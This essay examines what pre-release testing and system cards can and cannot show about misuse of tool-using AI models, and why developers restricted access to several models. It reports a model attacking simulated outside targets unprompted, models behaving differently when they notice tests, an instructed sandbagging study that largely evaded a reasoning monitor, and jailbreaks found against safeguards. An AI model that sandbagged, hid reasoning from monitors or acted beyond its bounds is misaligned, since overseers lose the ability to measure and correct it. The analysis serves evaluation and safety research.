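# What pre-release tests can and cannot say about the misuse of AI models with tools

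## What system cards test, and what they say the tests cannot show

A system card is the document a developer publishes about an AI model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release. Its subjects range from factual errors and political bias to the help a model might give someone planning an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, is about 245 pages long. On misuse, the deliberate use of a model to do harm, developers concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. They also describe their safeguards against misuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account.

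Developers use the results of pre-release tests to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. But they test the model in environments they set up themselves, which differ from those where people later use it. A user can connect a model to tools, which are software outside the model that it can call, such as a browser, a command line or a security scanner. No developer can test every combination of tools before release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge limits to what their tests establish.

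### One set of exercises, three questions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model receives the source code of some software and an isolated environment to attack, and it passes if it recovers a protected piece of data called the flag. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, recovered one of the 22 flags.

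Suppose a user of Sol sees this figure and goes ahead anyway. The user connects the model to a commercial security scanner, gives it notes on past break-ins, lets it run for a week, and has a second model check each attempt and restart the ones that fail. If OpenAI's testers tried none of this, the one-in-22 figure is still accurate for the set-up they tested, but readers can infer little from it about the user's set-up.

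Sandbox Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. The model works as an agent, meaning it completes a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. A program called a scaffold gives the model instructions, memory, tools and repeated attempts. The imagined user has changed the scaffold and the tools but not the model. Testers vary the scaffold and tools too, and their effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of is called elicitation.

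Even thorough testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers try some of the setups that people could build around the model, which vary in prompts, tools, running time and number of attempts. On the same tasks, the testers' best score therefore cannot exceed the best score achievable with any setup. A high score shows that the model can do the tasks, but a low score shows only that the tested setups were not enough. How informative a low score is depends on how well those setups cover what users will build.

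A system card may cover three separate things about misuse: what the model can do, what it will do when asked, and what its safeguards stop. These are easy to confuse because a model that declines to answer looks much like one that can't.

To measure ability, testers often use a safeguards-off version, from which the developer has removed some or all safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both call theirs "helpful-only". A cruder method is to count refusals as correct answers. OpenAI did this for a 60-question test on the practical obstacles to making biological weapons, where Astra scored 63.33% on its original answers and 90.00% with refusals counted as correct. The expert baseline is 80%, so whether Astra falls above or below it depends only on how refusals are counted.

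Developers use such results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their policy requires stronger protection. OpenAI's policy has a High level and, above it, a Critical one. OpenAI judged that its GPT-5.6 models did not reach Critical in cybersecurity because they could find flaws and pieces of attacks but, in testing, could not attack a well-defended target from start to finish on their own. That judgment may well have been right, but it was inferred from the models' failure in tests, which give only a lower bound on what a model can do. It therefore depends on how well the testers elicited the models' abilities, in a way that a verdict of "Critical" would not.

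Other tests of ability measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. For biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline was what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker.

A model's measured willingness to launch attacks can depend heavily on a few words in its prompt. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, the model attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. No user had asked for these attacks, so the figures reflect the model's own conduct more than misuse.

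In November 2026, tests of one model gave different answers to the three questions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of OpenAI's newest model, which shared an underlying checkpoint (a saved state of the model) but had different safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, asked the variants for help with evading biological screening. An early variant rarely refused when the outer classifiers were off, but every variant refused with full production safeguards on. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. The production result alone would have shown that the safeguards held on this test, but not how much the refusals depended on them.

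Tools bear on all three questions, but they complicate safeguards most because so much of the relevant ability serves both protection and attack. Someone who asks where a program is weak may be its maintainer. In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI describes a user who combines "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow. If a test scores one request at a time, every step of such a workflow can pass.

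### What the developers concede

OpenAI gives the plainest warning about untried tools and scaffolds. Its testers tried several elicitation methods on Astra, but it writes that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". It says that additional prompting or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), longer runs, novel interactions and other forms of scaffolding might bring out more. The warning covers its outside testers' results as well as its own.

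When OpenAI's security experts had Astra try to break into a browser and an operating system, they made a serious effort to elicit its abilities, giving it web access and up to 64 subagents. They did not offer it expert knowledge or steer its research, because they wanted to measure what it could do alone. But OpenAI notes that in most agent-assisted work of this kind, a human researcher points the agent at promising places and pulls it out of dead ends. A skilled attacker would presumably do the same. The experiment therefore measures the model's autonomy well, but not what an expert could do with its help.

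The companies also use the opposite phrase. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests abilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model thinks before it answers. Turning it to the maximum is a sensible way to find the top of that one scale, but it doesn't show what the model could do with tools that the testers didn't connect. Anthropic similarly describes estimating a "capabilities ceiling" by reporting the highest score across several versions of Mythos Preview. In both cases, the ceiling is the highest result the testers reached. The wording in the Astra card, published in September 2026, is more accurate, and it would be better if the companies kept to it.

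Running time and the number of attempts also limit what the tests can show. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, five attempts succeed about 5% of the time and five hundred succeed more than 99% of the time. OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each flaw in ExploitBench, a benchmark on turning known flaws into working attacks. In SRE-Bench, a benchmark on taking apart software without its source code, OpenAI reports results for one attempt and for four. An attacker with money can buy many more attempts. The formula somewhat overstates the attacker's chances, since a model that fails for lack of an idea may fail in the same way five hundred times. Even so, a near-zero score on a few attempts is weak evidence about what a determined user could do.

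The length of a test also affects its result. Astra needed 29 hours for its first working attack on the browser, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. Outside testers rarely have much time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. The UK AI Security Institute studied whether overseers can monitor Astra's reasoning in what the card calls "a limited amount of testing time", and could not complete the part that involved agents. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on November 13, four days before release.

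Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". For the same reason, OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used to judge whether a model had reached the High level in cybersecurity. The replacements are quickly becoming saturated too. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. Given four attempts, it solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench in the same system card that introduced the benchmark.

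A perfect score may also overstate a model's skill. In one ExploitBench task, Astra was given a description of one flaw, failed to exploit it, then recalled a different published flaw from memory and exploited that instead. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities in training inflated the scores, and built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still far outperformed Sol on that version, which suggests that memory explains only part of its performance.

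Simplified targets can make a model look more capable of real attacks than it is, whereas a weak scaffold makes it look less capable. For whole attacks, testers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent has to get from a first foothold to a final goal. A range without defenders to watch the alarms or cut off a suspicious machine is easier to attack than a guarded company's network. Tests on single programs also simplify the target. OpenAI describes the ExploitBench target as "not a full Chrome renderer or production browser deployment", and the browser that Astra first broke lacked some of the protections of the official version, which Astra broke after a further 12 hours. A test result is still a lower bound on what the model can do in the tasks tested, but it doesn't guarantee success against a different target outside the laboratory. Restrictions on the agent can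 have the opposite effect and make a test harder than a real attack. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, kept its exercises off the public internet, where a real attacker could look things up.

Some caveats in a system card mean that the test was too easy, so a caveat is not always a sign that the model is more dangerous than it looks.

The tested model may also differ from the one people use. For its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) warned that "exact performance numbers for the model used in production may vary slightly" because of system updates, final parameters, system prompts and other factors. Such differences are usually minor for benchmark scores but can be large for willingness and safeguards, as the change in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals between one variant and the next shows. Slow tests add to the problem because testers must begin them before training ends. Anthropic,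 for example, ran its expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview and relied on automated scores to argue that the released model was comparable.

Users also don't all get the same access to a model. In a staged release, a developer gives access to a few users first and widens it in steps. Under trusted access, vetted users receive abilities that are blocked for everyone else. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would be the first to do advanced cybersecurity work with it, and that a programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend defensive use. A test result for "the model" is of limited use unless readers know which group's access it reflects.

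The last limit that system cards concede is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research found stated suspicions of a test in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), relays OpenAI's finding that the newer model shows more such signs than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he counts similar scores from one model to the next as a decline.

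A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort misuse results in two ways. It may behave better than usual, and so appear less willing to help an attacker than it is. It may also hide an ability by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. OpenAI writes that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was instructed to underperform, so the result does not show that it would do so on its own. But monitoring a model's reasoning is currently not a reliable way to check whether a low score reflects its real ability.

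When a model recognizes that it is being tested, it is uncertain whether a given result overstates or understates the danger. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra correctly spot flaws in the simulation and attack anyway, but could not say how far spotting the flaws explained the attack. If the model attacks only when it believes that nothing is real, the test exaggerates the danger. But the institute also cited earlier incidents in which models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds.

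### Judgement in place of measurement

Once its model had saturated the objective tests, Anthropic had to use weaker evidence to decide whether the model was safe to release. It relied on trends in performance, which it calls highly noisy and backward-looking, and on staff reports about the model's strengths and weaknesses, which it calls inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable. The company says its judgements of ability "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". Late in the process, it also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and it is not confident that it has found them all.

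Anthropic's admission differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI's lower-bound sentence concerns what the tests leave out, and a company could write it even if its results were perfectly clear. Anthropic describes tests that no longer give clear results even about what they cover. A better scaffold would do little to fix that. Harder tasks would help, at least until models solve those too.

The companies also differ in how directly they address later use. OpenAI states in the Astra card that untried interactions and scaffolds could bring out behaviour that no tester saw. Anthropic only implies this, by calling its biological evaluations "bounded measurements" of ability and pointing to the variety of attackers and to new technologies that arrive on unpredictable timelines. The o1 warning about production figures is narrower, since it covers changes to the model and its settings but not what people might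 attach to the model.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that a system's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. It too points to models that can tell tests from real use. The evaluation gap is a broader concept than the lower bound, because it covers tests that overstate usefulness or risk as well as tests that understate them.

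In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities, but cannot establish upper bounds, reliably forecast what future models will do, or robustly assess the risks from AI systems that act on their own. They regard these as fundamental limits of current methods, which more effort will not remove, and conclude that evaluations should not be the main means of ensuring safety.

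Tests can be useful without proving that nothing can go wrong, as they are for aircraft. Engineers usually have a margin, meaning some grounds for thinking that real loads will stay well below the ones they tested. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that, with enough effort from evaluators, tests can assess certain misuse risks, because a human attacker has to elicit the model's capabilities too. If a well-funded team with months to work and a version without safeguards cannot get a model to carry out an attack, a lone criminal with the public version probably cannot either.

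That inference holds only if the testers searched harder than users will, with tools at least as good. This seems a fair assumption for a lone criminal, but a much shakier one for a state, or for a very large number of users who each try something different and share what works. New tools also keep appearing after the testers have finished, some of them from the developer. For example, OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and on September 29 added an appendix on dots, a line of always-on agents that run on the same model.

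## The case for restricting access when later uses cannot be tested

A developer that can't test everything users will build can still choose who gets a model and which of its abilities they can use. OpenAI did this in February 2019, when it held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in steps, and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The feared harm did not appear, but it is hard to tell whether the caution helped, because the model may have been too weak to do much damage.

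### The argument and what it needs

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets out a complete argument for restricted release, but their announcements contain the parts of one:

1. Pre-release tests miss some of the ways people will use a model.
2. Some of the missed uses could do severe harm.
3. A developer can widen access more easily than it can withdraw it.
4. A restricted phase gives defenders time to prepare and gives the developer information.

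If all of this is true, a developer should begin with few users or reduced abilities, and widen access as it learns more.

Developers already acknowledge in system cards that tests miss some uses. But the case for restricting access also requires a substantial chance that the missed uses include a dangerous one, and weak tests alone don't establish that. Suppose a developer initially assigns probability *q* to its model having some dangerous ability, and its test would detect the ability with probability *d* and never gives a false alarm. If the test doesn't detect the ability, the remaining probability is *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*). With *q* at 10%, a test that catches the ability nine times in ten lowers the probability to about 1%, while one that catches it one time in five lowers it only to about 8%. Finding nothing with a weak test therefore reduces the developer's estimate of the danger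 only slightly, but never increases it. The developer needs some other reason for concern, such as an earlier model that nearly had the ability.

Restricting access is justified only if the possible harm is severe, because restriction burdens legitimate users and a developer can deal with minor abuse after release by closing accounts and updating filters. In its threat model for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. The model also has to make a real difference to the attacker. OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that each scenario takes. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 describes the danger as help that malicious actors couldn't have got from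 other sources, such as search engines. Holding back a new model doesn't protect anyone if a freely available one already gives the same help.

How hard it is to withdraw access depends on how the developer granted it. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could keep a copy and OpenAI could not have recalled it. The newer models discussed here run on servers operated by the developer or its cloud partners, so the developer can switch them off quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on June 12 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. The law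 firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the US use of export controls.

Withdrawing a hosted model is therefore technically easy, but it is much harder in other respects. Anthropic can add Mythos 5 users one vetted organisation at a time, but it could only remove Fable 5 users all at once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic protested against recalling a commercial model available to hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness in its safeguards. A developer with that many customers has strong reasons not to withdraw a model on its own initiative. Withdrawal also doesn't undo earlier misuse, since an attacker who used the model to find a flaw in someone's software still knows about the flaw. This last point is the best support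 for the premise, and it applies more to cyberattacks than to abuses that need the model's help every time, such as spam.

Extra time helps defenders only if they can fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities elsewhere. When Anthropic announced its restricted programme for Claude Mythos Preview, it said it had reported several serious flaws found by the model and that maintainers had patched them. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details now, and it planned to publish those details once a fix was in place. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Models that are good at turning known flaws into working attacks make the time between a fix's release and its installation more dangerous. The restriction must also be enforced against compromised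 accounts and approved users who exceed their permissions, both of which are in OpenAI's threat model for Astra.

During a restricted release, the developer learns mainly about the people it lets in. Vetted defenders can show whether the model is useful, what legitimate security work looks like, and how often the safeguards interfere with it, but not much about what criminals would try. Anthropic had a version of this problem with Mythos Preview. It explained that, because of the unusual way it was releasing the model, it had to rely on its generally available models for both its intelligence on attackers and its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for defeating its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. A restricted phase is therefore a good way to learn how to loosen safeguards for defenders, but it is unlikely to reveal much of the unforeseen misuse that motivates restricting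 access.

### When tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability

Sometimes a developer adds protections because it cannot tell from its tests whether the model is dangerous. This reason depends on the limits of testing more than any other reason does, since a better test might remove the uncertainty.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. The decision followed from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Versions of the policy in force before 2026 required Anthropic to determine whether each model needed a given level of protection, so it paid close attention to whether tests could rule a dangerous ability in or out. Anthropic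 had ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections for earlier models. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied them even though it had not established that the model was capable enough to need them.

Two months later OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about ChatGPT agent, a product that could do research on the web, operate a browser, run code on a command line and connect to a user's files. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the product as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's policy defines High as able to give meaningful help to a novice trying to cause severe biological harm. The company says it does "not have definitive evidence" that the product can do this.

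The test results were mixed. On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, the agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model in the comparison but lower than the median expert, who scored 42%. On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, it scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among PhD experts, but below 80%, the experts' consensus score. On 350 virology questions with images, it did no better than earlier models, all of which had already passed the average human score of 40%.

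Tools accounted for some of the clearest gains. SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on tasks where searching and combining sources helped little, and better on tasks where it helped more. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5, though ten questions are too few to measure the gain precisely. The product also appeared to change during SecureBio's testing. Afterward, the agent often answered after one short step of reasoning, and its scores on some other question sets fell below o3's. This makes the results weaker evidence of the agent's highest ability.

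Seven outside specialists also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that had no safeguards. They thought it could save a trained researcher a great deal of time, but that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and that some of its errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months. None of this shows whether a novice could succeed with the agent's help.

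OpenAI was cautious mostly because of the trend across models. Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the High level, and OpenAI argued that several small improvements, none decisive alone, could together bring a model to that level. The trend gives a prior reason to think the danger is near, which weak tests alone can't provide. Considering it also addresses a problem with comparing each model only with the one before. If every step is small enough to approve, a developer can cross a threshold without any single test showing that it has.

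This kind of caution has no obvious stopping point. If tests show only the minimum a model can do, a developer that can't rule out a danger in one model is unlikely to rule it out in a more capable successor. Anthropic has put its ASL-3 classifiers for chemical and biological misuse on all its recent frontier models. That is tolerable because the classifiers cover a narrow range of requests and cause most users very little inconvenience. The same reasoning would be much harder to accept if failing to rule out a danger meant withholding every later model.

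Both companies released their models, Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, to the public, with limits on what people could do with them. OpenAI also limited some of ChatGPT agent's tools. At launch, it turned off memory and allowed the command line only a few kinds of network request. It did this mainly to stop hidden instructions on web pages from hijacking the agent, not to prevent biological misuse. But a developer worried about untested combinations of tools can also remove some tools instead of excluding some users.

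### When tests find one: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic instead based its most restrictive decision on what its own tests had found. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it only to partner organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. The tests had shown that the model could find zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. In many cases it could also turn them into exploits, or working attacks, with very little human guidance. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to develop exploits, particularly its skill at combining partial attacks into complete ones.

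Cybench is the least informative of the three tests Anthropic used to measure these abilities. It consists of 40 exercises from four hacking competitions, but Anthropic ran only 35 because of limits in its infrastructure. Mythos Preview solved all 35 on each of ten attempts, so the benchmark is saturated.

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from a general description of each flaw. Anthropic gave the model one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't seem like much of a reason to keep a model from the public.

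The third test grew out of earlier work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147 but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla fixed the flaws in the next version, Anthropic made the task into a test. The model receives 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and gets five attempts starting from each, for 250 in total. It earns half marks for partial control of the program and full marks for running its own code. In figures Anthropic published in June, Mythos Preview earned full marks on 70.8% of attempts.

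Mythos Preview was free to look through all the crashes and pick the most promising, and almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, so the result doesn't mean that it could exploit 70.8% of the flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still did better than its predecessors. Over both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 had exploited one, unreliably. The target was also easier to attack than a real browser, because Anthropic ran Firefox's code engine without several protections, including the sandbox that normally contains an attack. The test does show that the model could reliably recognise a promising flaw and exploit it, which is a large part of an attacker's skill.

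An outside tester, whom Anthropic doesn't name, tried an early version of Mythos Preview on cyber ranges. It was the first model to complete one, and it carried out a simulated attack on a corporate network that the tester estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The tester concluded that the model could attack small company networks by itself if their security was weak. That condition matters because the ranges had outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, and nobody was defending them. The model failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

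These failures are also less reassuring than they look. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, and the tester expected a higher limit to bring better results. By June, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos Preview completed an industrial control simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. If this is the range that the model failed in April, which is unclear, one of the findings that made it look less dangerous held for about two months. However, no model had completed the institute's new corporate range, which had some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine.

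The limits of testing played a fairly small part in this decision. Anthropic's tests found a dangerous ability, which perfect tests would also have found. Uncertainty about tools and running time strengthened the case for restriction, since the true ability could only be greater than the measured one, but Anthropic would have had a case without it. Anthropic had no way to let defenders use the ability while stopping attackers, because either might ask the model to find a flaw and show that it is exploitable. For Glasswing partners, Anthropic's classifiers monitored such requests without blocking them, so that the partners could do their work. For a future general release, the company planned to block plainly malicious uses and, in many or most cases, exploit development too. In April, it limited access to chosen users instead of using those blocks.

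A capability threshold did not force the decision either. Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The part of the system card that applies the policy covers chemical and biological weapons and risks from AI systems that act on their own or speed up research, while a separate chapter covers cyberattacks. Under the policy, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would have stayed low even if it had released the model to everyone. The company's written rules would therefore have allowed it to release a model that it considered too dangerous to release. The decision reflects well on Anthropic's judgement in this case, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy and can't count on the same decision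 next time.

### The same kind of finding, a wider release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rules did cover cyberattacks. Its policy places a model at the Critical level if the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical, real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level.

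Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is the most striking number in the announcement but the least important for that verdict. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and its scoring recognises 16 stages on the way to a complete exploit. The model gets a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, while the Critical level is about flaws nobody has found yet.

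The newer version of the test, which OpenAI built so that models could rely less on memory, contains 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on these flaws, and it also happened to find and use two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra can't have memorised those two, so finding them is better evidence of real skill than any score on the known flaws.

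The verdict rests mainly on experiments that OpenAI's experts supervised. Astra broke into a browser. In less than 12 hours, it also found several unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and gained full control of it from an ordinary user account. OpenAI has not named either product because some copies may still be unpatched.

It is debatable whether this amounts to "many" systems, as the policy's first condition requires. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system in detail. Irregular tested Astra more broadly, on 226 challenges in real software and hardware, including browsers, phones and cloud databases. Astra solved 86 of them, while Sol had solved 34. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results may be compatible with OpenAI's, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and Irregular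 did not. Companies and testers may also mean different things by "hardened". Either way, OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of its own rule. It summarises the finding as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so the verdict already partly accounts for what users might attach to the model.

Two days after the announcement, OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted its use for the most advanced cybersecurity work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, that the first testers are responsible for protecting critical infrastructure and include the US government. OpenAI declined to name the organisations involved. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the safeguards were well adjusted. Individual members of Daybreak Blue have to turn on extra account security.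 OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

OpenAI's own tests show that the type of account greatly affects what users can get Astra to do, although the underlying model is the same. With the standard safeguards that apply to the public, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked it to demonstrate a flaw by building an exploit. With Daybreak Blue, which is for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission to test their own defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue did not remove every limit. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of unrestricted cyber requests.

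Tests found similar dangerous abilities in Mythos Preview and Astra, but the companies released the models quite differently because Anthropic did not think its safeguards were ready in April, while OpenAI thought its own were sufficient in September. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks to strengthen them. When OpenAI tested Astra with known techniques for getting around safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The released product has further layers of protection that monitor what Astra doesn't refuse. Four outside companies tried to defeat the safeguards before release and found nothing that met OpenAI's standard for a serious failure.

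### When the safeguards are unproven: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. It released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but when its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, or most requests about biology and chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, went first to the Glasswing partners. Only some of the test scores that Anthropic published show why it thought the public version needed the safeguards.

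| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced in one attempt | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: average share of stages reached | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

On CyberGym, the restricted models are only slightly ahead of Opus 4.8, which was already publicly available, but on the Firefox test Mythos 5 succeeds ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Someone who looked only at CyberGym could reasonably have concluded that restricting access was pointless. Cheng and colleagues say the main change in Mythos Preview was in exploiting flaws, more than in finding them, which fits the difference between the two results.

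As with Mythos Preview, no threshold required Anthropic to act. Its separate compliance framework has two levels of cyber risk, and the company placed Mythos 5 in the lower one, which covers models that help with known methods of attack but still depend on people to complete large operations. Anthropic chose to add the safeguards because of the model's test scores.

It was unclear whether this release's safeguards would withstand an attack. They seemed to work very well in ordinary use, flagging 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, but the activity in those runs was undisguised. An attacker would look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards, and ideally a universal one, which would work for most harmful tasks.

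If testers can't find a jailbreak, they may overestimate a model's safeguards, just as they may underestimate its abilities if they can't get it to carry out an attack. In both cases the developer has to infer from a failed search that there was nothing to find. This reason for restricting access therefore depends heavily on the limits of testing, though the tests in question are of safeguards rather than abilities.

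Anthropic searched for jailbreaks in several ways. An automated attacker, which could split a task into smaller pieces and restart whenever the safeguards blocked it, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of mostly simple tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. The participants found no universal jailbreak, and only two that worked on a single task. But they couldn't automate their attacks through direct access to the model or rewind a conversation after a block, so real attackers would have had an easier time.

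Professional testers got further. Trajectory Labs, a security company, found a method that made Opus 4.8 exploit a flaw in Firefox, even though the model had safeguards much like Fable 5's. The company needed five days to adapt the method to the version Anthropic was about to launch. The UK AI Security Institute took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. About two days later, it could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but not to complete long tasks reliably. The institute was still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

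Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it doubts that any developer can rule out universal jailbreaks entirely. At the launch, it said it aimed to make such jailbreaks so slow and costly to develop that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely. It also began keeping customers' data from these models for 30 days to help it recognise attacks spread over many requests. This is a sensible response to uncertainty about the safeguards, but it leaves much of the work of preventing misuse until after release.

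Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the public even though it considered its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and released Fable 5 on that basis. The safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, which made Fable 5 of little use for the Glasswing partners' security work. Vetting those partners gave Anthropic another way to identify defenders. More precise safeguards would reduce the need for two versions, even if nobody learned anything new about the model's abilities.

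The restrictions on biology had more to do with an ability that Anthropic could not confidently rule out. Its threshold for new kinds of biological weapons concerns whether a model can replace the world's leading specialists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The result that worried it most came from a harmless exercise. Six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an imagined plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, but two of the pairs without a specialist did better than every pair with one. Graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

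Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is worrying, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion. There were only three pairs on each side, and all six used the model, so the exercise doesn't show how the same people would have compared without it. In another trial, five teams planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. Given this evidence, Anthropic chose the safer assumption, much as it had with Opus 4 a year earlier. The drawbacks were greater this time, because the new classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry, while the old ones had covered a small set of questions about weapons.

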